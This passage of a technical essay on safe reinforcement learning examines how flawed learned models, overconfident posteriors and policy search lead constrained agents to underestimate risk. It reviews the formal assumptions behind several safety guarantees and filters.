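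Dupuis and colleagues also state that their upper bound becomes useless once $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ reaches $\ln(1/q(A))$, which is 4.6 nats for a 1% event and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. The bound therefore tolerates a larger divergence for rarer events, though it may still be far above the limit the designer wants. Variational inference minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so a small training loss does not rule out a large $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is infinite when $q$ ignores the locked door.

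### A confidence bound on the risk

Further error can enter after the agent has computed its posterior exactly. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) study finite environments in which the agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Bayes' rule adds one to the relevant count after each transition, so the agent doesn't need to approximate the posterior.

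Their agent wants confidence that its risk is low. They define the risk of an action as the probability of entering an unsafe state within $m$ steps if the agent takes the action now and afterwards takes the actions it believes are safest. This risk is a polynomial $g$ in the unknown transition probabilities. To find its mean and variance under the belief, Mitta and colleagues replace $g$ by a straight-line approximation around the mean probabilities $\bar{\mathbf p}$:

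$$E[g] \approx g(\bar{\mathbf p}), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[g] \approx \nabla g^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla g ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the belief and $\nabla g$ is the gradient at the mean.

The first approximation, the risk in the mean model, is exact if no simulated path uses the same state and action twice, because the agent's beliefs about different pairs are independent. Otherwise it has the problem shown by the repeated pushes on the door. The second approximation can be too small even when no pair is repeated. Suppose an accident requires two slips in different places, and the agent's belief about each slip has a mean of 10% and the weight of ten observations. The true standard deviation of the risk is 1.52 percentage points, but the approximation gives 1.28 because it leaves out the product of the two variances.

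The agent then combines the two numbers using Cantelli's inequality. For any random variable with mean $E$ and variance $V$, and any confidence level $C$,

$$\Pr\!\left(\text{risk} \le E + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}\right) \ge C .$$

The inequality is exact and requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. The result is approximate because it uses the estimated mean and variance in place of the true ones.

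A margin based on Cantelli's inequality is much less sensitive to an understated variance than a Gaussian margin. For 95% confidence it is 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the Gaussian margin. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one and the mean is right, the Cantelli margin still guarantees 83% confidence. With the same understatement, a margin set for 99.9% confidence still guarantees 99.6%. The bound on the chance of error rises fourfold, whereas with a Gaussian margin the chance of error would rise 61-fold. Understating the standard deviation by a factor of $k$ multiplies the Cantelli bound by at most $k^2$. The drawback is extreme caution, since 99.9% confidence requires a margin of 32 standard deviations.

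Mitta and colleagues prove that their approximations become accurate as data accumulate, if the agent visits every reachable state and action infinitely often. But a cautious agent is designed to avoid some of those visits. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy early in learning or for actions the agent keeps rejecting, where a wrong estimate could matter most.

The test environment was a slippery bridge in a grid of 400 squares, where 4% of moves went in a random wrong direction. The agent looked two steps ahead. Each figure in the table is an average over ten agents.

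| Prior belief about slipping | Limit on risk | Entries into unsafe states | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Weak, overestimates slipping | 1% | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate and confident | 1% | 14.4 | 500 |
| Accurate and confident | 0.33% | 1.1 | 500 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, no limit | none | 990.5 | 1,500 |

The agent with the accurate prior had more accidents than the one that overestimated slipping. The accurate agent correctly put the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction at 1%, which let it walk right beside unsafe squares. The other agent put the chance at 6.25% and stayed one square further away. The accurate agent entered an unsafe state in about 2.9% of episodes. This rate is consistent with correct probabilities, because the 1% limit applied to each two-step prediction and an episode could last 400 steps. When Mitta and colleagues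 also gave the agents diagonal moves, the two priors led to almost the same number of accidents, 14.5 and 15.4.

The uninformative prior did badly for a different reason. Near any hazard, the agent judged every action to be above the limit. When that happens, the algorithm picks the action with the lowest expected risk, but the agent had no data to tell the actions apart, so it chose one at random and often repeated it from then on. Greater uncertainty makes an agent safer only if it has a safe action available and can recognise it.

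## How policy search selects for underestimated risk

An agent usually compares many policies before it acts. It looks for the highest reward among those whose predicted risk is within the limit, and some of these pass only because the model underestimates their risk. The model can therefore underestimate the risk of the policy the agent picks even if its risk estimates are correct on average over all policies.

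### A hundred risky candidates

Suppose an agent has 100 candidate policies, each with a true risk of 5%, and can use only a policy whose estimated risk is below 1%. For each candidate, the model has an independent 2% chance of estimating the risk at 0.5%. Otherwise it estimates 5.09%, so its estimates average 5%. An engineer who checked the model on a random candidate would find a serious error only 2% of the time. But the agent acts only if a candidate passes, so whenever it acts, it has underestimated the risk tenfold. The chance that at least one candidate passes is $1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$. This chance rises with the number of candidates searched, from 18% with 10 to 99.8% with 300.

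Having some safe candidates may not help much. Suppose 10 of the 100 have a true risk of 0.5% and the model always scores them correctly. On average, 1.8 risky policies then pass along with the 10 safe ones. If reward were unrelated to risk, the agent would pick a risky policy about 14% of the time. But riskier policies often earn more reward, for example when the shortest route runs along a cliff. If every risky policy earns more than every safe one, the agent picks a risky one whenever at least one passes, which happens 84% of the time.

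In practice the errors are correlated, because the same model scores every candidate. The table shows the earlier case, where all 100 candidates are risky and each has a 2% chance of passing, but with Gaussian errors that have the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one candidate passes | Average number that pass, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 2.3 |
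| 0.5 | 36% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2% | 100 |

Correlation between errors makes an unsafe choice less likely, but it makes an error harder to notice, because many candidates pass together and their agreement can look like confirmation. Policies that visit the same states tend to share errors, so a search across different parts of the environment has more independent chances to find a policy whose risk is underestimated. The 2% is only an assumption, and a shared error could be much more likely in a region without data.

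### The optimizer's curse

The same effect is known from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. According to their later *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), with three alternatives of equal true value, the estimate for the chosen alternative is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This error falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. With 100 equally good alternatives and independent Gaussian errors, it would be 2.5.

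Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply this to constraints. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they chose the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost was within a budget. The chosen strategy's true average cost exceeded the budget in 4.6% of cases when there were 7 candidates and in 8.0% when there were 21.

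The effect of noise on violations depended on which estimates it affected. When Kim and Jang added errors only to the cost estimates, violations rose from 12.8% to 14.0%. When they added errors only to the outcome estimates, violations fell to 6.3%, because the rule no longer singled out the strategies closest to the budget. A flawed risk estimate is therefore more dangerous when the agent is good at finding reward.

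They also tested a rule that limits the probability of exceeding the budget. They halved the predicted spread of costs and left the averages correct, much as an overconfident posterior would. In three simulated settings, the chosen strategy then had a 15% to 21% probability of exceeding the budget, against a limit of 20%. The damage was small partly because there were only about two dozen strategies to choose from, so the best one allowed was often well inside the limit. An agent that can adjust its policy continuously would have less margin.

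Smith and Winkler correct for selection by adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule. An exact posterior with a correct prior already includes this adjustment, so selection does not bias it, but an overconfident posterior adjusts too little. Suppose the true clearances of 100 paths past a hazard have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the measurements have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The path with the largest measured clearance will measure about 3.5 metres above average, but its true clearance will be only about 1.8 metres above. The correct posterior predicts this because it halves every measured difference from the average. A model that puts the standard deviation of the errors at half a metre shrinks the differences by only a fifth and predicts 2.8 metres. The same model is right on average for paths picked at random, so a test on random paths would show no bias.

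Real trials of the candidates would also solve the problem. Kim and Jang use a bound in which the number of trials needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By their formula, estimating every candidate's risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 41,500 independent trials of each candidate if there are 100, and 87,500 if there are a million. Simulated trajectories from the learned model can't replace these trials, because they share the model's errors. But where accidents are irreversible, the constraint is supposed to prevent real trials of dangerous policies.

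### Model exploitation

Researchers call this problem model exploitation when the agent searches inside a learned model of the environment. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated maze that moves through walls because the model wrongly allows it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value in the true environment. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly as the environment does. The proof covers finite environments and excludes models that give every policy the same value. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

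The theorem does not say that the reversal is large or that an optimiser will find it. The paper therefore also bounds its size. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the environment's predictions for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two can then disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides only if

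$$\varepsilon < \frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum return of 100, and a model that is never off by more than 0.1 percentage points, this allows reversals of up to 10. The paper's exact formula allows reversals of up to 9. Policy search can therefore seriously exploit even a very accurate model when the horizon is long.

Safety constraints are more vulnerable to estimation errors than rewards in another way. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that errors in a reward critic are harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates can make the policy unsafe. For example, a critic that halves every cost still ranks the actions perfectly, but a policy with twice the allowed cost would appear to satisfy the constraint.

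### Estimated and actual cost during training

Two papers measured this gap while agents were learning. They studied algorithms that lower the critic's estimate of future cost whenever the agent exceeds its limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why this step creates a bias of its own. If $Q_C$ is the true future cost and $\epsilon$ is an estimation error that averages zero, then

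$$E\big[\min_{a}\,(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a)\big] \;\le\; \min_{a}\, Q_C(s,a) .$$

If ten actions are equally risky and their risk estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is 1.5 too low on average. An agent that tries to be as safe as possible by choosing the action with the lowest estimate therefore also selects for underestimated risk. Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states. If every target is 0.1 too low in addition to the error it inherits, the total underestimate reaches 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

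Gao and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. For two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost in a range of environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a third method, SAC-Lagrangian, severely underestimated cost when checked against 100 test episodes, and complied poorly with the constraint. These experiments show that critics underestimate cost during optimisation, but not how much of the error comes from selection, since a critic can also be wrong because it lags behind a changing policy. Both studies measured expected cost, not the probability of a rare catastrophe.

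The gap is not always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task where an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step kept the errors small. The comparison covered only one task and measured reward, so it provides little evidence about the tail of a cost distribution.

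### Which errors experience corrects

An agent that overestimates the risk of an action avoids it, so it collects no data that could correct the estimate. Recorded data can have the same gap. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a cautious operator who always replaces a machine early. Even long records from this operator contain little about how worn machines behave.

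An agent that underestimates an action's risk will take the action and collect data, but for a while the data can make the error worse. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an accident and the agent believes the chance is 0.5%. The agent has a 36% chance of taking the action 20 times without an accident. That outcome would be 2.5 times as likely if the risk really were 0.5%, so it strengthens the agent's mistaken belief. Only an accident provides strong evidence against that belief.

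If the accident is irreversible, that evidence comes too late for the agent. Of 1,000 such agents, about 360 would still be running after 20 uses. A designer who pooled only the survivors' records would find over 7,000 uses and no accidents. By contrast, an agent that overestimates a reward tries the action, earns less than it expected and lowers its estimate, usually with little harm done. Optimism is therefore a workable way to explore when the uncertainty is about reward, but not when it is about irreversible harm.

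Even an accident that the agent survives helps only if it corrects the estimate that led to it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows this with a choice between a safe action that earns nothing and an unsafe one that earns 1. The cost model's training data contain no unsafe events, so the model predicts zero cost for both. When the agent takes the unsafe action, real feedback registers the violation and raises the weight on predicted cost. But the predicted costs are equal, so even an infinite weight gives the agent no reason to switch until it retrains the cost model on the accident.

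Gao and colleagues counter underestimation by storing unsafe states in a memory and raising the estimated cost of similar states. This greatly reduced violations in their experiments. The memory can't prevent the first accident of a given kind, because it holds only states where the agent has already incurred a cost.

### Penalising disagreement

A common reply is that the agent can protect itself by staying away from states where its ensemble disagrees. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form used in offline learning,

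$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a) ,$$

where $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model's errors lie where its members disagree, exploiting them no longer pays.

There is good evidence that disagreement is often high where the model's predictions are wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found this pattern in a maze they examined. They then used disagreement to choose where to collect 1,600 labels, each marking which of two predicted trajectories was more realistic. This raised the model's accuracy on mazes of that size from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they spread the labels evenly. In the robot model that Singh studied, disagreement identified the harder trajectories and also tracked the error within individual trajectories.

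But a search can defeat a penalty that works well on average. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction from four cost critics, so that a single underestimate cannot make an action look safe. Suppose the agent with 100 risky candidates uses four critics in this way. If each critic has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing a candidate, the chance that all four pass any of the 100 is about 0.002%. If half of each critic's errors are shared with the other three, the chance is 63%, not far below the 87% for a single critic. The critics remove almost all the risky candidates they disagree about, so any that still pass almost certainly do so because of an error that all four share.

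Adding members to the ensemble doesn't remove shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied ensembles of language models that grade text, but their algebra applies to any ensemble. Let each of $J$ members have the error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of each other. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) .$$

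The shared error does not affect the disagreement. With five members, a shared error of standard deviation 1 and individual errors of standard deviation 0.2, the mean is typically off by 1.0, while the disagreement is only about 0.18. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' outputs can reveal $c$, because the outputs would be identical if the true value were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measurement or further assumptions.

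Their bound on how much search can amplify such errors is more reassuring. If the mean's errors have Gaussian-like tails with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates is overestimated by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this only from $3.0\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$. But the bound holds only if the errors' tails get no heavier as the search adapts to earlier scores. A policy search that moves away from the training data can break this condition, because $\sigma$ grows.

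Whether the penalty works therefore depends on how well disagreement tracks error in the places the search reaches, and the evidence is weaker there. In an experiment reported in *BCPPO* (2026), removing part of the training data made an ensemble of cost critics disagree more about the missing region, and the AUC for recognising that region rose from 0.59 to 0.75. But disagreement became no better at ranking the critics' errors. Training the critics directly on observed costs did improve the ranking, which suggests that their shared bootstrapped targets partly caused the poor ranking.

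Vakalis found that in one family of world models, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions the correlation was 0.03, too weak to establish any relationship. The models' predicted trajectories also drifted towards the training data and away from what actually happened. An agent that calculates disagreement along such a trajectory could find little even when the real states are unfamiliar, because the predicted states resemble the training data.

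## What formal safety guarantees assume about the posterior

Some algorithms come with a proof that the agent will satisfy its safety constraint. The proof derives a bound on risk from an assumption about the learned model, and the derivation can be valid even if the assumption is false. If 5% of the doors a robot uses lock behind it, but its model gives that event zero probability, a correct calculation from the model will still put the robot's probability of returning at 1. Judging a guarantee therefore requires knowing what it assumes about the posterior and whether anyone has shown that a deep network meets that assumption.

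### Sampling from the exact posterior

*Cautious Bayesian MPC*, by Wabersich and Zeilinger, combines model predictive control with posterior sampling. At the start of each learning episode, the agent draws one model from its posterior and plans as if that model were true. It explores because it sometimes draws a model in which an untried plan looks good. To limit the danger, it also tightens its constraints, so that its plans stay some distance inside the original ones. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove a bound on the expected number of unsafe episodes.

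Arguments of this kind rely on a property of exact posteriors. Given the data $\mathcal D$, the true model $\theta^*$ and the drawn model $\hat\theta$ have the same distribution, so for any function $g$ that the data determine,

$$E[g(\theta^*) \mid \mathcal D] = E[g(\hat\theta) \mid \mathcal D].$$

The agent doesn't know how well the best plan for the true environment would perform there, but on average this equals how well the best plan for the drawn model performs in that model. The remaining difference is between a plan's performance in the drawn model and its performance in the true environment, and it shrinks as data narrow the posterior.

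Suppose a robot's belief about the position of an edge is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The robot draws one position from this belief and plans to stop 3.29 metres short of it. If the belief is calibrated, the difference between the drawn and true positions is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$ metres, so the robot goes over the edge 1% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 2 metres but the robot still draws from its narrower belief, the difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{1+4} = 2.24$ metres, and the robot goes over the edge 7% of the time.

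Dropout, variational inference and ensembles do not produce exact posterior draws, so the equation above does not hold for them, and no deep network is known to meet the requirement of exact draws. Even with exact draws, the bound is an average over environments sampled from the prior. An expected total of one unsafe episode is compatible with a 1% chance of an environment with a hundred unsafe episodes.

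### Error bars that hold everywhere

An agent can do without the exact posterior if its error bars are wide enough. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, build a safe exploration algorithm on this premise. They call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f^*$ satisfy

$$|\mu_{n,j}(z) - f^*_j(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every state and action $z$, every predicted quantity $j$ and every episode $n$. Here $\mu$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma$ is its stated epistemic standard deviation, and the confidence multiplier $\beta_n$ widens the error bars.

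This definition is much stricter than the usual one for calibration. A model whose intervals miss the true function at 5% of inputs would score well on a benchmark for 95% intervals, but it fails this definition because a single miss violates it.

If the premise holds, safety follows quickly. Let $\mathcal M_n$ be the set of all dynamics that have stayed inside the error bars so far, and let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be the expected total safety cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $f$. The agent computes the pessimistic cost

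$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

Because the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal M_n$, the true expected cost of a policy $\pi$ can't exceed $P_n(\pi)$. The bound covers every policy at once, so an agent that searches through thousands of candidates will not find one whose cost it underestimates. The bound therefore avoids the selection problem that affects ordinary risk estimates, but only while the error bars contain the true dynamics.

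ActSafe starts from a set of policies that the designer already knows to be safe. It explores within that set where the model is most uncertain, and adds a new policy $\pi$ when it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ in the set. The condition is $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$, where $d$ is the allowed cost and

$$D(\pi,\pi') = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min(L_c\Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}) + T\,C_{\max}\min\!\Big(\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\,1\Big)\Big].$$

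Here $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step. The constants $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change, and $\sigma$ in this formula is the noise in the environment. The $L_c$ term covers the direct effect of a different action on the cost. The $L_f$ term covers the action's effect on later states, which in the worst case makes every remaining step costly.

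The condition is very conservative over long episodes. With 100 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the $L_f$ term stays below 1 only if $L_f\Delta_t/\sigma$ averages less than 0.0001. After a fixed number of exploratory episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues prove that the agent remains safe throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes.

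The theory uses Gaussian processes to satisfy the premise. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions with a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If the true dynamics belong to this space and their norm is at most $B$, a lemma guarantees that some multiplier $\beta_n$ makes the Gaussian process well calibrated. The designer still has to choose the kernel and $B$ without knowing the dynamics. With a continuous kernel, the space contains only continuous functions, so it excludes environments in which a tiny change in action makes the next state jump.

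The practical version of ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with neural dynamics models such as Dreamer, which lets the agent learn from camera images. The lemma does not cover these networks. As and colleagues note that the guarantees extend to other well-calibrated models, and for Bayesian neural networks they point to recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match held-out data. Matching held-out data on average does not establish that the error bars hold at every state and action. In simulated benchmarks, the deep version had significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods, which is good evidence that the design helps but does not show that the network meets the lemma's premise.

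A multiplier can correct some of the errors described earlier. In the robot model that Singh studied, disagreement ranked the errors well but was about 17 times too small, so multiplying it by a large constant would fix much of the problem. But if all members of an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, then $\sigma = 0$ and no finite multiplier widens the error bar. An ensemble trained only on level ground could agree on a wrong prediction just past the edge of a cliff.

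### A certificate for one given posterior

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, take the approximate posterior as given and ask what it implies about a policy. They compute the probability that a trajectory reaches a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and stays in a safe set $S$ until then. The calculation works backwards from the last step. If $V_k(x)$ is the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$, then

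$$V_N(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\,E\big[V_{k+1}(x')\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf 1_S(x)$ does the same for the safe set. The probability of success is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. Anywhere else, it is the average probability of success over the next states $x'$ that the Bayesian network predicts under the policy. For example, if a robot is two steps from the goal and has a 95% chance of completing each step safely, its probability of success is $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$.

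This average has no exact formula for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound. They divide the states into small cells and start with a bound of 1 for cells in the goal. For every other cell, the algorithm draws weights from the posterior and surrounds them with a small box of similar weights. It then uses interval arithmetic to find everywhere the system could land, from any state in the cell and with any weights in the box. If every landing place already has a bound of at least $v$, the box counts as safe. In the simplest version, the new bound for the cell is

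$$K_k(q) = v \cdot \eta^{\,n} \cdot \Pr(\text{weights in a safe box} \mid \mathcal D),$$

where $n$ is the number of state dimensions and $\eta$ is the share of the noise that the calculation covers in each. The theorem is that $K_k(q) \le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in cell $q$.

A safe policy can have a low bound because the calculation is conservative. It counts a box as unsafe if even one landing place is bad, and it counts all the weights it did not sample as failures. It also treats large noise as a failure. With $\eta = 0.99$ and four dimensions, as in the main experiments, this alone lowers the bound by 3.9% per step, so a state ten steps from the goal can't have a bound above 67%. In one test on a network with three hidden layers, the average bound rose from 0.621 to 0.867 when Wicker and colleagues sampled more weights, with the same network and policy.

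This calculation uses the posterior twice, to predict the next states and to calculate how much probability the safe boxes contain. Wicker and colleagues state that their results are "valid w.r.t. a specific BNN posterior", and a shorter version of the work, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), has the same restriction. If the posterior leaves out a hazard, the bound can be high and mathematically correct while the policy is unsafe in reality. The recursion also redraws the weights at every step, which can understate the spread of outcomes even with an exact posterior.

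The method can also search for the policy with the highest bound. It works backwards in the same way, trying 100 possible actions in each cell and keeping the best. Wicker and colleagues tested this on a simulated puck that must slide around obstacles to a goal. The puck's state has two positions and two velocities, and its dynamics model is a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They first let the agent learn a policy from reward, then computed a new policy to maximise the bound. On the hardest of three obstacle layouts, the new policy raised the share of states with a bound above zero from 19% to 91%.

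Maximising the bound exposes the agent to the selection problem from policy search. The new policies mostly avoided obstacles, but Wicker and colleagues found exceptions in areas that the agent had explored poorly during the network's training.

Computation limits the method to small problems. On 90 processor cores, certifying a policy over 50 steps took six hours and finding a new one took eight. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so the tests with up to 48 dimensions covered only one step at a time.

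### The same task with two posteriors

On one obstacle layout, Wicker and colleagues also compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a method they call variational inference, which gave epistemic uncertainty 5 to 10 times smaller.

| Policy and inference method | Simulated success | Average certified bound | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, variational inference | 0.832 | 0.399 | 70% |
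| Learned, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.789 | 0.212 | 64% |
| Maximised bound, variational inference | 1.00 | 0.762 | 85% |
| Maximised bound, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.94 | 0.789 | 81% |

For the learned policies, the narrower posterior from variational inference gave an average bound almost twice as high as the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to variational inference underestimating uncertainty. That is plausible, and it would mean that an agent can get a better certificate by using a worse posterior. After the search for a better policy, however, the bounds were nearly equal and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was slightly higher, so a narrower posterior does not always give the higher bound.

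The experiment shows that the certificate is sensitive to the inference method, but not that any certificate failed. In all four cases, the simulated success rate was above the average bound. The two numbers also measure different things, because the bound is averaged over all states while the success rate is the share of simulated trajectories that succeeded. A certificate would fail if the real system succeeded from some state less often than the bound for that state.

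It isn't clear that the success rates could reveal such a failure. The paper describes its plotted trajectories as simulations on the Bayesian network in one place and as runs in the real environment in another. A simulation on the network can check the calculation but not the posterior, because any errors in the posterior affect both the simulation and the certificate.

The learned policies also differed, along with the width of the posterior, because each was trained with its own network. The method labelled variational inference was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights that gradient descent passes through during training. It does not maximise the usual variational objective, and here it had no prior over the weights. The difference in bounds may therefore not carry over to the mean-field approximations that other researchers use.

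Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a better reference, but the certificate still treats a finite sample as the whole posterior. The sample for this layout contained 500 networks. If the draws were independent, a hazard with a posterior probability of 0.1% would be absent from all 500 in 61% of runs, and the certificate would then give it no weight.

A poor model does not always produce a high safety bound. Wicker and colleagues varied how long they trained the SWAG network. After 10 passes through the data, its predicted trajectories were far from the true ones, and the resulting policies and bounds were also worse. Longer training improved all three. Large prediction errors can therefore lower a bound, for example when the predicted trajectories miss the goal. Errors are dangerous when they make an unsafe policy look safe, and the bound alone can't be used to tell these errors from good predictions.

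### Filters that plan with an ensemble

A predictive safety filter checks each action an agent proposes while learning. The filter searches several steps ahead for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no safe plan, it continues with the last safe plan it found.

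*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter, XMPSC, which uses an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids around the planned path that should contain the system's future states. The filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints. Gronauer and colleagues argue by induction that the agent then always has a safe plan, because it can follow the previous one back to the terminal set.

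The argument assumes that at every step the true state lies inside at least one of the ensemble's ellipsoids. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model "very strong", since a network can be accurate only where it has data. They offer their experiments as evidence, not proof, that the assumptions hold in typical tasks.

Even an ensemble drawn from the exact posterior would not reliably satisfy this premise. At the door that locks with probability 5%, XMPSC would keep the robot out if any of its five ensemble members predicted a lock. In 77% of cases none would, and the robot would enter. Its overall chance of being trapped would fall only from 5% to 3.9%, and if it entered, the chance would still be 5%.

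XMPSC had fewer violations than other reinforcement learning methods on four simulated tasks. When Gronauer and colleagues added a rough physical model whose parameters were 20% off, violations fell by about another factor of ten. This improvement from better predictions suggests that the ensemble alone often failed to capture the real trajectory.

### A guarantee inside the certain set

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, restrict the filter to regions where the ensemble should be accurate. Their filter, UPSi, separates the noise that the networks predict from the disagreement between them. For a single predicted quantity with noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$ and disagreement variance $\hat\sigma^2$, its measure of certainty is

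$$G = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2}.$$

$G$ is close to 1 when the disagreement is small compared with the noise. The certain set consists of the states and actions for which $G$, averaged over the state dimensions, is at least a threshold $\xi$. In one dimension with $\xi = 0.9$, the disagreement's standard deviation can be at most a third of the noise's. Plans must stay inside the certain set, which stops the filter from relying on predictions in regions where the members disagree.

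Averaging over dimensions weakens this protection, because a state can count as certain even when the model is completely uncertain about one dimension. The Drone task has 12 state dimensions and a threshold of 0.9. If the model were certain about 11 of them and completely uncertain about the twelfth, the average would be $11/12 \approx 0.92$, which is above the threshold. The same can happen on Cartpole, which has four dimensions and a threshold of 0.7, but not on Pendulum, which has two dimensions and a threshold of 0.9.

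Inside the certain set, UPSi predicts one tube and widens it at every step. The general formula uses matrices for the shape of the ellipsoids. In one dimension it reduces to a sum of half-widths:

$$r_{k+1} = |F|\,r_k + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma + e_k .$$

The factor $F$ determines how much of a deviation remains at the next step after feedback has partly corrected it. The largest possible noise is $\sqrt\epsilon$ standard deviations, and $e_k$ bounds the error from treating the dynamics as linear. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system could reach. With further assumptions about the terminal set and the tubes, they also prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

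These theorems rely on assumptions about the ensemble's errors. The filter uses disagreement among the networks to determine where it may plan, but not to widen the tube. The proof therefore assumes that, everywhere in the certain set, the average prediction is unbiased and no network understates the noise. It also requires bounded noise and known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change.

Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that a designer can ensure sufficient noise estimates by starting training with a large variance, and that bias is typically negligible in networks with enough capacity. The second argument is weaker, because networks can agree and still be wrong. In the crash simulations, nine of ten ensemble members agreed on the same wrong prediction. UPSi would include such a prediction in the certain set.

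Ensemble members can also fit a shared error as noise. This raises $\bar\sigma^2$, so $G$ rises and the region looks more certain than it is. The larger $\bar\sigma^2$ also widens the tube, which may then still contain the true state. If the ensemble's predicted variance does not reflect the error at all, the tube does not widen to cover it.

### What the UPSi experiments tested

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube theorem on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained the ensemble on 30,000 simulated runs, supplied the true noise bound and smoothness constants, and assumed that the plan stayed inside the certain set. The tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. This supports the derivation when its premises are true or nearly true, but it does not test whether the certain set excludes bad predictions.

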